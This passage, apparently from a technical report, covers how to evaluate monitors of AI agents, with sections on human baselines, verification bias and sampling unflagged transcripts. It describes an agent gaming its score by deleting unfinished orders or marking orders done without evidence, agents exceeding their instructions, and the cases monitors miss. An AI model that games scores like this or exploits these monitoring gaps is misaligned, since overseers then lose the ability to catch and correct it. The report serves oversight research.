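An elaborate monitor may perform well because of its method or just because of the model that runs it. Researchers can measure what the method adds by comparing the monitor with the same model given a plain prompt. Running the same method on a smaller model shows how much the larger model contributes.

*No One Monitor Fits All* compared five monitoring strategies on five models and two types of agent task. The strategies included questioning the agent and having other models debate its behavior. GPT-5 needed only direct monitoring. GPT-4o gained 0.31 in AUROC from a blind debate, in which the judge saw the debaters' arguments but not the transcript. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less from any strategy. An elaborate method that is worth the money with one model could therefore be unnecessary with its successor.

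Other papers report better results for weak monitors. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* found that a better way of organizing how a monitor reads a transcript let weaker models monitor stronger agents. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reported that training a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, made it better at detecting scheming than Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other prompted commercial models. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that current monitors often do better with less information, so a cheap monitor that reads less may even be more accurate.

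In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested a rule and models of different sizes on the same 60 runs of an agent that matched orders with delivery records. The agent could raise its score dishonestly by removing unfinished orders from the count or by marking orders complete without evidence. It tried one of these exploits in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35 others. AUROC here measures how well the rule or model separates the exploits from the honest failures whose scores were too high.

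| Monitor | Exploits caught | Honest failures flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part rule | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |

At a fixed threshold, Llama seems to behave very differently under the two prompts. The AUROCs are much closer, which suggests that the second prompt mostly made Llama more likely to flag any given case. A company that reviews a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases might see little difference between the prompts. All of these figures are uncertain because there were only 14 exploits.

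The rule scored almost perfectly because its two conditions were the definitions Kezendirane used to label the exploits. He therefore treated it as a reference rather than a competitor.

He also tried 25 scripted runs of an exploit that neither the rule nor any prompt mentioned, in which the agent completed extra orders to raise the completed share. The rule caught none of them, and neither did Gemini, which usually detected the extra work but did not classify it as manipulation. Llama, with its second prompt and the full log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest runs. But all its explanations for those flags incorrectly described the agent as removing orders, so reviewers who relied on them could easily have dismissed the flags.

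Simple methods can also beat language models when nobody has written the answer into the rule. Kezendirane cites Laksh Advani's 2026 study of agents that falsely claimed success. On two benchmarks, no language-model judge had an AUROC above 0.65, and lightweight classifiers, including some that use word frequencies, did better.

### Overlap and added value

The number of bad transcripts each method finds does not show how much one adds to the other. Suppose that 12 of the rule's 20 catches in the running example are also among the monitor's 60:

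| | Rule finds it | Rule misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor finds it | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Monitor misses it | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The monitor's added value is 48 if the company keeps the rule and can review both lists. If the monitor replaces the rule, the company gains those 48 but loses the 8 that only the rule finds, so the net gain is 40.

A method that catches fewer unsafe runs in total can still catch some that another method misses. In the rule-gated study, the full audit caught 66 unsafe runs and the tuned gate caught 59. The full audit alone caught ten, so both methods caught the other 56, and the tuned gate alone caught three.

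Together, the monitor and the rule find 68 bad transcripts, but staff would need more than 500 reviews to find them, or 950 if the two lists share 50 transcripts. In that case, the company should compare the 68 with the number of bad transcripts in the monitor's own top 950, which could also be 68 or more. Comparing the 68 with the monitor's 60 would be misleading because the combined list takes more reviews.

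Within the original budget, the company can add transcripts from the rule's list only by dropping some of the monitor's. It loses the fewest bad transcripts by dropping from the bottom of the monitor's list. Suppose the last 100 transcripts on that list include 3 bad ones, the 100 before those include 5, and none of these 200 is on the rule's list. Suppose also that the first 100 transcripts found only by the rule include 5 bad ones and the next 100 include 1.

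| Reviews from monitor | Reviews from rule | Bad transcripts found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 60 |
| 400 | 100 | 57 + 5 = 62 |
| 300 | 200 | 52 + 6 = 58 |

The best of these splits finds only two more bad transcripts than the monitor alone, although the rule catches eight that the monitor misses. Moving reviews to the rule helps as long as the next transcripts on the rule's list are more likely to be bad than the ones staff would drop from the monitor's list. The company should choose the split on development data and freeze it before the test, so that no one can tune it to the test results.

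Combining the signals in one ranking may work better than splitting the budget, as it did in Huang and colleagues' defect model. The best monitor to add may be one that makes different mistakes from the first, even if it is weaker alone. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* built 12 monitors from GPT-4.1-mini with different prompts and training. The best combination of three improved detection 2.4 times as much as three identical monitors did. A company that can afford three runs of a monitor should therefore compare three copies with a more varied group before it pays for a larger model.

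## Human triage as a baseline

In the running example, human triage finds 2 bad transcripts a week and the monitor finds 60. Most of that gap comes from how few transcripts people can read, not from how well they judge them.

### Four kinds of human baseline

Researchers use the phrase "human baseline" for several different things, and a monitor that beats one of them may lose to another.

| Baseline | Who chooses | What the comparison can show |
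|---|---|---|
| Unaided readers | Staff who skim transcripts without seeing the monitor's output | Whether the monitor finds more than the same staff hours would |
| Incident reports | Employees who notice trouble while doing other work | Whether the monitor misses things that people already notice |
| Trained specialists | Experts with the time and tools to examine each case | Whether the monitor's judgment is close to the best available |
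| Assisted people | Staff who see the monitor's flags, scores or explanations | Whether people do better with the monitor than without it |

People assisted by the monitor are not doing human triage in the strict sense, because the monitor contributes to the result. If they outperform unaided readers, the company learns that the combination works, but not how well the monitor would do alone.

Researchers sometimes take a human baseline from other sources instead of measuring one. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent that investigates security alerts recognized 97.1% of the real attacks among 794 cases and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. For context, the paper reports that experienced analysts typically recognize 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from general operational data, so the analysts had different cases, and they worked under time pressure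 with incomplete information. The comparison therefore can't establish that the agent is better at spotting attacks, although it may well be.

### Deriving the triage figure

A full review takes 20 minutes, so the budget of 500 reviews is 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. For triage, staff spend half of that time on two-minute skims and the other half on full reviews of whatever looked suspicious. Suppose a skim picks out 80% of the bad transcripts it meets and 10% of the harmless ones:

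- Transcripts skimmed: 5,000 ÷ 2 = 2,500, or 2.5% of the week's output
- Bad transcripts among them: 2.5% × 100 = 2.5
- Bad transcripts picked out: 80% × 2.5 = 2
- Harmless transcripts picked out: 10% × 2,497.5 = about 250
- Full reviews available: 5,000 ÷ 20 = 250, almost exactly enough

Each skim takes two minutes and leads to a 20-minute review about one time in ten, so triage takes an average of four minutes per transcript. Staff can therefore cover five times as many transcripts as they would with full reviews alone. They catch 80% of the bad transcripts they skim, which is why triage finds four times as many as the random audit.

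More accurate skimming would not help much. Staff who never made a mistake could spend nearly all their time skimming, but they would still cover only about 5,000 transcripts and find 5 bad ones. They would need about 12 times as many hours to find 60 bad transcripts, as the monitor does.

Two minutes is also an underestimate for long transcripts. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a hack by a group of AI agents, which left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. METR used AI models to help and spent roughly $400,000 on them.

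#### When both sides get the same short list

To compare judgment separately from reading capacity, a company can give its staff and the monitor the same short list of transcripts. Suppose a simple rule selects 2,000 transcripts, 40 of them bad. Staff skim the whole list with the error rates above. The monitor uses its looser threshold, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| | Staff | Monitor |
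|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts picked out | 32 | 36 |
| Harmless transcripts picked out | 196 | 98 |
| Minutes of skimming | 4,000 | 0 |
| Minutes of full review | 4,560 | 2,680 |

Both sides now finish within the 10,000 minutes, and the monitor's lead shrinks from a factor of 30 to 36 against 32. A slightly different list could reverse that lead. The whole-week comparison is the right one for deciding whether to run a monitor at all, but the short list is more useful for deciding whether people should be able to overrule the monitor.

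### Conditions to match and report

A human baseline has more moving parts than a simple rule, and each of these conditions can change the result:

| Condition | What to match or report |
|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per transcript, and any deadline |
| Tools | Search, logs and the ability to run code, for both sides |
| Training | Experience with agent transcripts, and practice on labeled cases |
| Agent's reasoning | Whether each side could read what the agent wrote about its own plans |
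| Pay | The reward for a catch and the penalty for a false alarm |
| Fatigue | Length of sessions, with results for early and late cases |
| Prevalence | The share of bad cases, and what reviewers knew about it |

Trained people can be much less likely to follow bad AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on easy identification tasks in which an AI system gave wrong advice. After adjusting for other differences, cadets followed the advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

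Recruiting the cheapest people available can therefore make the human baseline unfairly weak. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. Five of them used online crowd workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none.

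*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports experiments in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same reward. However, prevalence still affected their performance more than reward did.

A fair test could give the monitor and the human reviewers different access to the agent's reasoning, letting each use whatever input suits it best, as long as the developer reports the difference. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. It did worse when Anthropic added that material.

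Short tests of human triage miss the effects of fatigue. The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy* describes a vendor-supported experiment that randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate security alerts with or without AI. During the study, the unaided analysts' reports became 27% less detailed, while the assisted analysts' reports stayed as detailed or became slightly more so.

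### Why people miss rare cases

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in visual search. People missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% of trials did.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too. Their targets are very rare in practice. For example, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

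People miss rare targets partly because they become less willing to report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that correct detections and false alarms both fall, and searchers decide more quickly that nothing is there. They also look directly at fewer objects. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that attention is the main problem, because searchers disengage more often when they rarely find anything.

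This is why a test in which half the cases are bad overstates how many bad cases people would catch when such cases are rare. At the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found, people would catch 93% of bad cases in the test but only 70% when one case in 100 was bad. In the running example, one case in 1,000 is bad. Boredom and changing expectations don't affect a monitor that scores each transcript separately, so its recall need not fall in the same way. The balanced test also overstates people's false alarm rate, because they raise more false alarms when they expect to find something.

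If the 80% detection rate for skims came from a balanced test, the true rate might be 60%, and triage would find 1.5 bad transcripts a week instead of 2. That difference is tiny compared with the 60 that the monitor finds. On the short list, however, staff would find 24 instead of 32, and the monitor's lead would grow from 4 to 12.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases with known targets did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

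All of this evidence comes from searching images, which is a different task from reading a transcript. The direction of the effect probably carries over, but the 30% miss rate is not a sound basis for forecasting misses in transcript review.

Prevalence can distort a comparison even when people only judge what other methods have selected. In the running example, 12% of the monitor's 500 transcripts are bad, but only 0.1% of the random audit's are. If reviewers missed 10% of the bad transcripts in the monitor's sample and 30% in the audit's, they would confirm 54 from the monitor and an average of 0.35 from the audit. Reviewer error alone would raise the measured lift from 120 to 154.

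### Users who approve an agent's actions

Permission requests are a natural test of how people triage unaided. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's earlier account of the classifier, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

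A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests.

The August article also reports an experiment that gives much better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, the setting in which the classifier decides instead of the user. The published totals imply this breakdown:

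| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

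The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment mainly tested whether people were paying attention. The testers are a weak human baseline because they were interrupted in the middle of coding and had no project of their own to lose. Staff whose whole job is review would probably do better. The experiment also counted only catches, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real commands and other tool calls, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

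Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who keep manual approval may do riskier work.

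The choice of test cases can favor people too. In the earlier account, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Many came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action. Comparing the classifier with employees on those cases would be circular, since some were included because an employee had caught them. Anthropic noted that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the classifier is compared with. It considered the classifier a substantial improvement on no checks but arguably a step back from careful manual approval.

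### Matching what staff report

OpenAI used incident reports as its baseline in March 2026, stating that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. The monitor had also flagged behavior that nobody reported. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that flagging every reported interaction means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

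Suppose employees in the running example happen to find 5 of the week's 100 bad transcripts, and the monitor flags all 5. It matches every staff report, yet its recall is 60%. A monitor that caught only those 5 would also match every report, as would one that flagged all 100,000 transcripts, so a match rate also needs a review budget.

The number of reports also matters. If a monitor flagged all of 10 reported cases, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it flagged all of 100, the limit would be about 3%. Neither figure would apply to misbehavior that employees do not notice, which is what an agent that deliberately hides its actions would produce.

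Staff reports are still worth collecting, because a monitor that missed problems busy employees had spotted by accident would have a serious flaw. A company could learn more by recording how each employee noticed the problem. Catching 20 problems that employees noticed because a database had been deleted is less impressive than catching 20 that they found by reading the agent's code closely. The company should also count only reports that employees made before they saw the monitor's flag.

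OpenAI has since broadened its tests. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring system.

### Radiologists with and without AI

Breast cancer screening offers a much stronger comparison with specialists. In many European programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also saw the system's advice.

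The table combines detection rates from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
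|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it did show that.

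This is good evidence because random assignment gave both arms comparable groups of women, the prevalence was that of real screening, and the readers were specialists doing their normal job. Interval cancers also revealed misses in both arms that the readers had not recognized at the time. Companies that monitor AI agents can similarly discover misses from damage that surfaces later, though well-hidden sabotage may never surface.

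MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working in pairs, so it cannot show how the AI would do alone. The ScreenTrustCAD trial came closer because the AI and two radiologists read the same examinations, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

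In a third study, AI-STREAM, radiologists in Korea reading alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The review pooled the three studies for completeness but advised against using the combined figure, because the studies addressed different questions. The same caution applies to averaging a monitor's lead over skimmers, specialists and assisted staff.

Laboratory comparisons can also mislead in the opposite direction from the prevalence effect. According to *ESR Essentials*, AI had a higher average AUROC than radiologists on standard mammograms in special reading studies (0.87 against 0.81), but the two performed about the same when researchers compared AI with past readings from routine screening. Radiologists in routine practice may have had more information, and their decisions had helped determine which cancers were found. Matching the prevalence therefore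 does not make a comparison fair if other conditions differ.

### Analysts misled by a wrong verdict

People who see a monitor's verdict may stop looking for what it missed. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured this with 167 professional security analysts. Each sorted 25 emails, five of them malicious, that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the study.

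The trial had three groups. A control group of 52 worked through the emails in random order with no AI. An "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it flagged as malicious first. A "blind" group of 59 also got the flagged emails first but did not know that an AI had sorted them. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

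The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted some by changing its verdicts and writing plausible explanations for them.

| Type of email | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but the agent called it harmless | 46% wrong | 17% wrong |
| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious | 54% wrong | 48% wrong |
| Harmless, and the agent called it harmless | 14% wrong | 35% wrong |

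A false all-clear made analysts far more likely to miss a malicious email. False alarms misled them less, and the small difference they made could be due to chance.

Even so, the agent made the team much more productive. Bono calculated that analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent flagged would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. That figure assumes that the agent is perfect and about 12% of emails are malicious. If 20% are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall, the figure falls to 3.1. As in the running example, most of the gain came from choosing what people read. By comparing the aware and blind groups, Bono attributed 83% of the gain to reviewing only flagged emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

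Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent calls harmless, because they will usually agree with it. That makes sense for a team that wants to clear its queue. But a team that wants to know what the agent missed should hide its verdict from analysts, since analysts who didn't see it caught 83% of the same malicious emails.

Specialists in other fields make similar mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25% and agreed with the AI, and 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

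### When people are both rival and judge

People usually decide which transcripts are really bad. If the same people also provide the triage baseline for the monitor, their triage is scored against their own judgments.

On the short list of 2,000 transcripts, staff find 32 of the 40 bad ones and the monitor finds 36. If their mistakes are unrelated, both find about 29, only staff find 3, only the monitor finds 7 and neither finds 1. A company that treated the 32 bad transcripts staff found as the complete set would measure staff recall as 100% and the monitor's as 29 out of 32, and it would count the monitor's 7 extra catches as false alarms. If people instead labeled only what the monitor had flagged, the monitor's recall would appear perfect and the 3 bad transcripts that only staff found would not be counted.

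Disagreements between human and AI verdicts are often about definitions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant in a security operations center, where its verdict matched the analysts' on 72 tickets and conflicted with it on 7. In all seven conflicts, the assistant had called the ticket malicious and the analyst had closed it as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant. In other cases, the analysts had closed tickets as benign because the system had already blocked the traffic. A study that took the analysts' verdicts as truth would have counted all seven conflicts as errors by the assistant.

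A company can avoid most of these problems by separating the two jobs:

1. Write down what counts as bad before anyone starts, including what to do about attempts that failed.
2. Put every method's selections in one pile with a random sample of other transcripts. Shuffle them and remove all scores, flags and signs of who chose what.
3. Have two people label each transcript independently. Neither should have done the triage or built the monitor.
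4. Have a third person settle disagreements, also without knowing which method chose the transcript.
5. Match the labels to the methods only after the labels are final.

Shuffling also removes the distortion from prevalence, because reviewers no longer have separate piles, one of which they expect to contain more trouble. If a company cannot hide the monitor's verdict, it can at least ask reviewers to record their own decision first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance on AI advice.

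Blinding can noticeably change the result. Suppose reviewers recognized all 60 of the monitor's catches in the running example but missed bad transcripts among the other 40 at the rates in Bono's trial. Reviewers who saw the monitor's all-clear would recognize about 22 of the 40, and the monitor's recall would appear to be 73%. Without the verdict they would recognize about 33, and it would appear to be 64%, much closer to the true 60%. (The next section deals with correcting for the errors that remain.)

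The company should publish how often the labelers disagreed, but overall agreement is a poor measure when few transcripts are bad. Suppose two people label 1,000 transcripts. Both call the same 50 bad, the first alone flags 10 more, and the second alone flags another 15. They agree on 97.5% of all transcripts, but on only two thirds of the 75 that at least one of them called bad.

It also helps to repeat the comparison with each person's labels. If the monitor made 58 catches to the simple rule's 22 under one person's labels, and 49 to 24 under the other's, it would have caught at least twice as many either way, and the company could be fairly confident that the monitor was better. If the monitor caught more under one person's labels and the rule caught more under the other's, the company would need a clearer definition of misbehavior before it could choose between them.

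## Estimating what the monitor missed

Once staff have labeled the 500 transcripts the monitor flagged, the company knows the monitor's precision but not its recall. Recall also depends on how many of the 99,500 unread transcripts are bad (40 in the running example).

Ignoring the unread transcripts leads to verification bias, a known error in studies of diagnostic tests. If doctors biopsy only the patients whose scans look suspicious, the cancers that the scan missed are never recorded, and the scan appears to catch nearly all of them. A monitor's catch rate is overstated in the same way when its flags determine which transcripts people read.

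Checking a sample of unflagged transcripts does not remove the bias unless the company also weights the results. Suppose staff find 60 bad transcripts among the flagged ones, then check 3,000 unflagged ones and find one more. Pooling the labels would give a recall of 60 out of 61, or 98%. But staff read every flagged transcript and only about one in 33 of the others, so the one miss represents about 33. The estimated recall is then 60 out of 93, or about 64%.

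Verification bias also favors the monitor over its baselines. The simple rule made 20 catches, and 12 of them are among the monitor's 60. A company that labeled only the monitor's flags would count all 60 of the monitor's catches but only 12 of the rule's, so the monitor would seem to catch five times as many as the rule instead of three times as many.

### Why flagged transcripts cannot bound the misses

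No statistical method can solve this problem using the flagged set alone. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that determines what people will read, such as software that selects documents for lawyers to review.

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the reviewers. For example, two companies could have the same monitor, the same scores and the same 500 flagged transcripts, but none of the 99,500 unflagged transcripts is bad at the first company and all of them are bad at the second. Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts see the same thing at both, so any method must give both companies the same upper limit on misses. That limit has to be 99,500 to be correct at the second company. The labels are therefore consistent with any recall from 0.06% to 100%.

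Nobody would expect every unflagged transcript to be bad, but that judgment rests on other evidence, such as earlier audits or experience with the agents. A company that relies on this evidence should describe it.

### Checking the unflagged pool

The remedy is to draw a random sample from the unflagged pool. As in discovery sampling, finding no misses in the sample limits how many the pool is likely to contain.

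Suppose staff check 3,000 of the 99,500 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find none bad. If 97 of the unflagged transcripts were bad, a sample of this size would miss all of them about 5.1% of the time, by the hypergeometric formula. If 98 were bad, it would miss them all slightly less than 5% of the time. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the monitor missed at most 97 bad transcripts and that its recall is at least 60 ÷ (60 + 97), or about 38%.

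That is a disappointing return on six weeks of reviewer time, since the monitor's true recall is 60%. It is also a lucky result. With 40 bad transcripts in the pool, staff would be more likely to find at least one:

| Bad transcripts found in 3,000 checks | Chance of this result | 95% upper bound on misses | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 97 | 38% |
| 1 | 37% | 155 | 28% |
| 2 | 22% | 206 | 23% |

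The lower bound on recall is a worst case that the data cannot rule out, and the company should report it next to the best estimate. For a sample with one bad transcript, the company could report an estimated recall of 64% and a lower bound of 28%.

#### The rule of three

The rule of three is a quick approximation for clean samples. If none of *n* randomly chosen items is bad, the share of bad items in the pool is probably no more than 3 ÷ *n*. If the true share is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 checks find no misses, the limit is 0.1%, or about 100 misses in the unflagged pool, which is close to the exact answer.

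The 3 applies only to 95% confidence and a sample with nothing bad in it. For 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, it becomes 4.7 if staff find one bad item and 6.3 if they find two.

#### The price of a tighter bound

The number of checks needed rises quickly as claims about recall get stronger. The next table assumes that no check finds a missed case and that staff use all 500 of their weekly reviews for these checks.

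| Misses to rule out | Clean checks needed | Weeks of review | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 or more | 3,000 | 6 | 38% |
| 50 or more | 5,800 | 12 | 55% |
| 20 or more | 13,800 | 28 | 76% |
| 10 or more | 25,800 | 52 | 87% |

In the running example, the company would almost never complete the third row. The pool contains 40 bad transcripts, so the chance that 13,800 checks would all come back clean is about 0.25%.

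Choosing transcripts more cleverly would not reduce the number of labels needed by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that ruling out *m* misses in an unflagged pool of *N* transcripts requires labeling on the order of *N* ÷ *m* of them, even if reviewers choose each transcript based on what they have already read. They imagine hiding *m* bad transcripts at random in a clean pool. A reviewer who reads *T* transcripts has at most an *m* × *T* ÷ *N* chance of finding one. If the reviewer finds none, the pool looks exactly like a clean one, and the reviewer will wrongly clear it.

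For 20 misses in 99,500 transcripts, *N* ÷ *m* is 4,975. A procedure that wrongly clears a pool at most 5% of the time, and correctly clears a clean pool at least 95% of the time, needs at least 90% of that number on average, or about 4,500 labels. The simple random check needs about three times as many. Another method might need fewer labels than the random check, but no method could meet both error limits with a few hundred.

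The figures are much better when bad cases are common. In an example from the same paper, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers check 300 of the rejected sentences and find none relevant, which limits the misses to 853. They also check 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, so the filter must have found at least 4,983. With only 800 labels, they can claim a recall of at least 85%. At least 5% of these sentences were relevant, compared with 0.1% of the transcripts in the running example.

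#### Using the random audit

A company that already runs a weekly random audit does not need a separate check of the unflagged pool. The monitor flags only 0.5% of transcripts, so nearly all of the audit's picks are unflagged anyway. (The saving from sampling only unflagged items grows with the share flagged. In the sentence example, where the filter selected 30%, a random sample of all sentences would need 431 labels instead of 300.)

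The company can also pool several weeks of audits. Auditing 500 transcripts a week for six weeks gives about 3,000 checks, and the monitor finds about 360 bad transcripts in that time. If every check of an unflagged transcript is clean, there are at most about 600 misses over the six weeks, so recall is at least 38%, the same as before. The audit would need 500 reviews a week on top of the monitor's. The result would also be a six-week average, which would be hard to interpret if the monitor changed partway through.

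#### Fixing the monitor before the check

These bounds are valid only if the company settles on the monitor, the threshold and the sampling plan before anyone looks at the new labels. Suppose staff check 3,000 transcripts and find one miss. A developer adds an instruction to the monitor's prompt so that it catches this miss, then scores the same sample again. The sample now has no misses, and the bound seems to fall from 155 to 97. But the developer has corrected only the miss in the sample, and the others may all remain. The old labels are useful for improving the monitor, but measuring the new version requires a fresh sample.

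A company that wants to choose among several thresholds after seeing the labels needs more checks. With ten candidates, ruling out a 1% miss rate in the unflagged pool takes 528 clean checks for each instead of 299. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also describe a method that needs fewer checks if the company sets its target in advance. The company tests the loosest threshold first, moves to stricter ones until one fails, and uses the last threshold that passed. Each test can use the full 5% error allowance.

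### Strata and weights

Staff can usually get a better estimate from the same number of checks by using the monitor's scores to sample more heavily where misses are likely. In the running example, the looser threshold flags 5,085 transcripts, 90 of them bad. The 4,585 transcripts flagged only at the looser threshold therefore contain 30 of the 40 misses. The 94,915 transcripts that neither threshold flags contain the other 10.

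The company can treat these two groups as strata and sample each at its own rate. To estimate the total number of misses, it gives each bad transcript it finds a weight of one divided by that transcript's chance of selection. The table shows three ways to divide 3,000 checks between the groups. The last column is the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses. The estimate itself averages 40 in every case.

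| Checks of near misses | Checks of low scorers | Bad transcripts found on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 2,862 | 1.2 | 36 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 10.0 | 26 |
| 825 | 2,175 | 5.6 | 24 |

The first row uses uniform sampling, which checks both groups at the same rate. The third uses Neyman allocation, the most precise division, which gives each group a share of the checks proportional to its size times its standard deviation. Uniform sampling would need more than twice as many checks to be as precise. A real company would have to guess the best division from earlier audits, but a rough guess, like the one in the second row, can work almost as well.

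The company has to weight its results by group. With the third division, each bad transcript found among the near misses represents about 6 in the pool, and each one found among the low scorers represents about 44. If the company ignored these weights and applied the sample's raw rate to the whole pool, it would estimate about 190 misses instead of 40. It also has to sample every group. If it used all 3,000 checks on near misses, it would find about 20 bad transcripts but learn nothing about the other 94,915 transcripts.

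Strata can improve the estimate but worsen the guaranteed upper bound. Suppose the third division finds five near misses and no bad low scorers, which is close to what the company should expect. Splitting the 5% error allowance equally between the two groups gives upper bounds of about 61 and 159, or 220 in total. Uniform sampling would give a smaller upper bound in most weeks, because it checks more of the low scorers, where most of the uncertainty lies. A company should therefore decide whether it needs an estimate or a guarantee before it designs the sample.

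An inaccurate score can still be useful for forming strata. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped language models' answers by the models' stated confidence. That confidence was often far too high, but sampling randomly within each group and weighting the results by group size still gave accurate estimates of how many answers were right.

Their results also show that dividing the checks poorly can increase the error. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, 200 labels gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points when every confidence group got the same number of checks. The error was 2.5 points when checks were in proportion to group size, nearly as low as with the best possible division. Equal shares did badly because most answers fell into one or two large groups. They do well in the running example because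 most of the misses are in the small group.

### Audits with a model judge

Another way to save reviewer time is to have a second language model judge a large number of transcripts and then correct for its mistakes. If people have measured the judge's recall and false-positive rate on labeled cases, the correction is simple:

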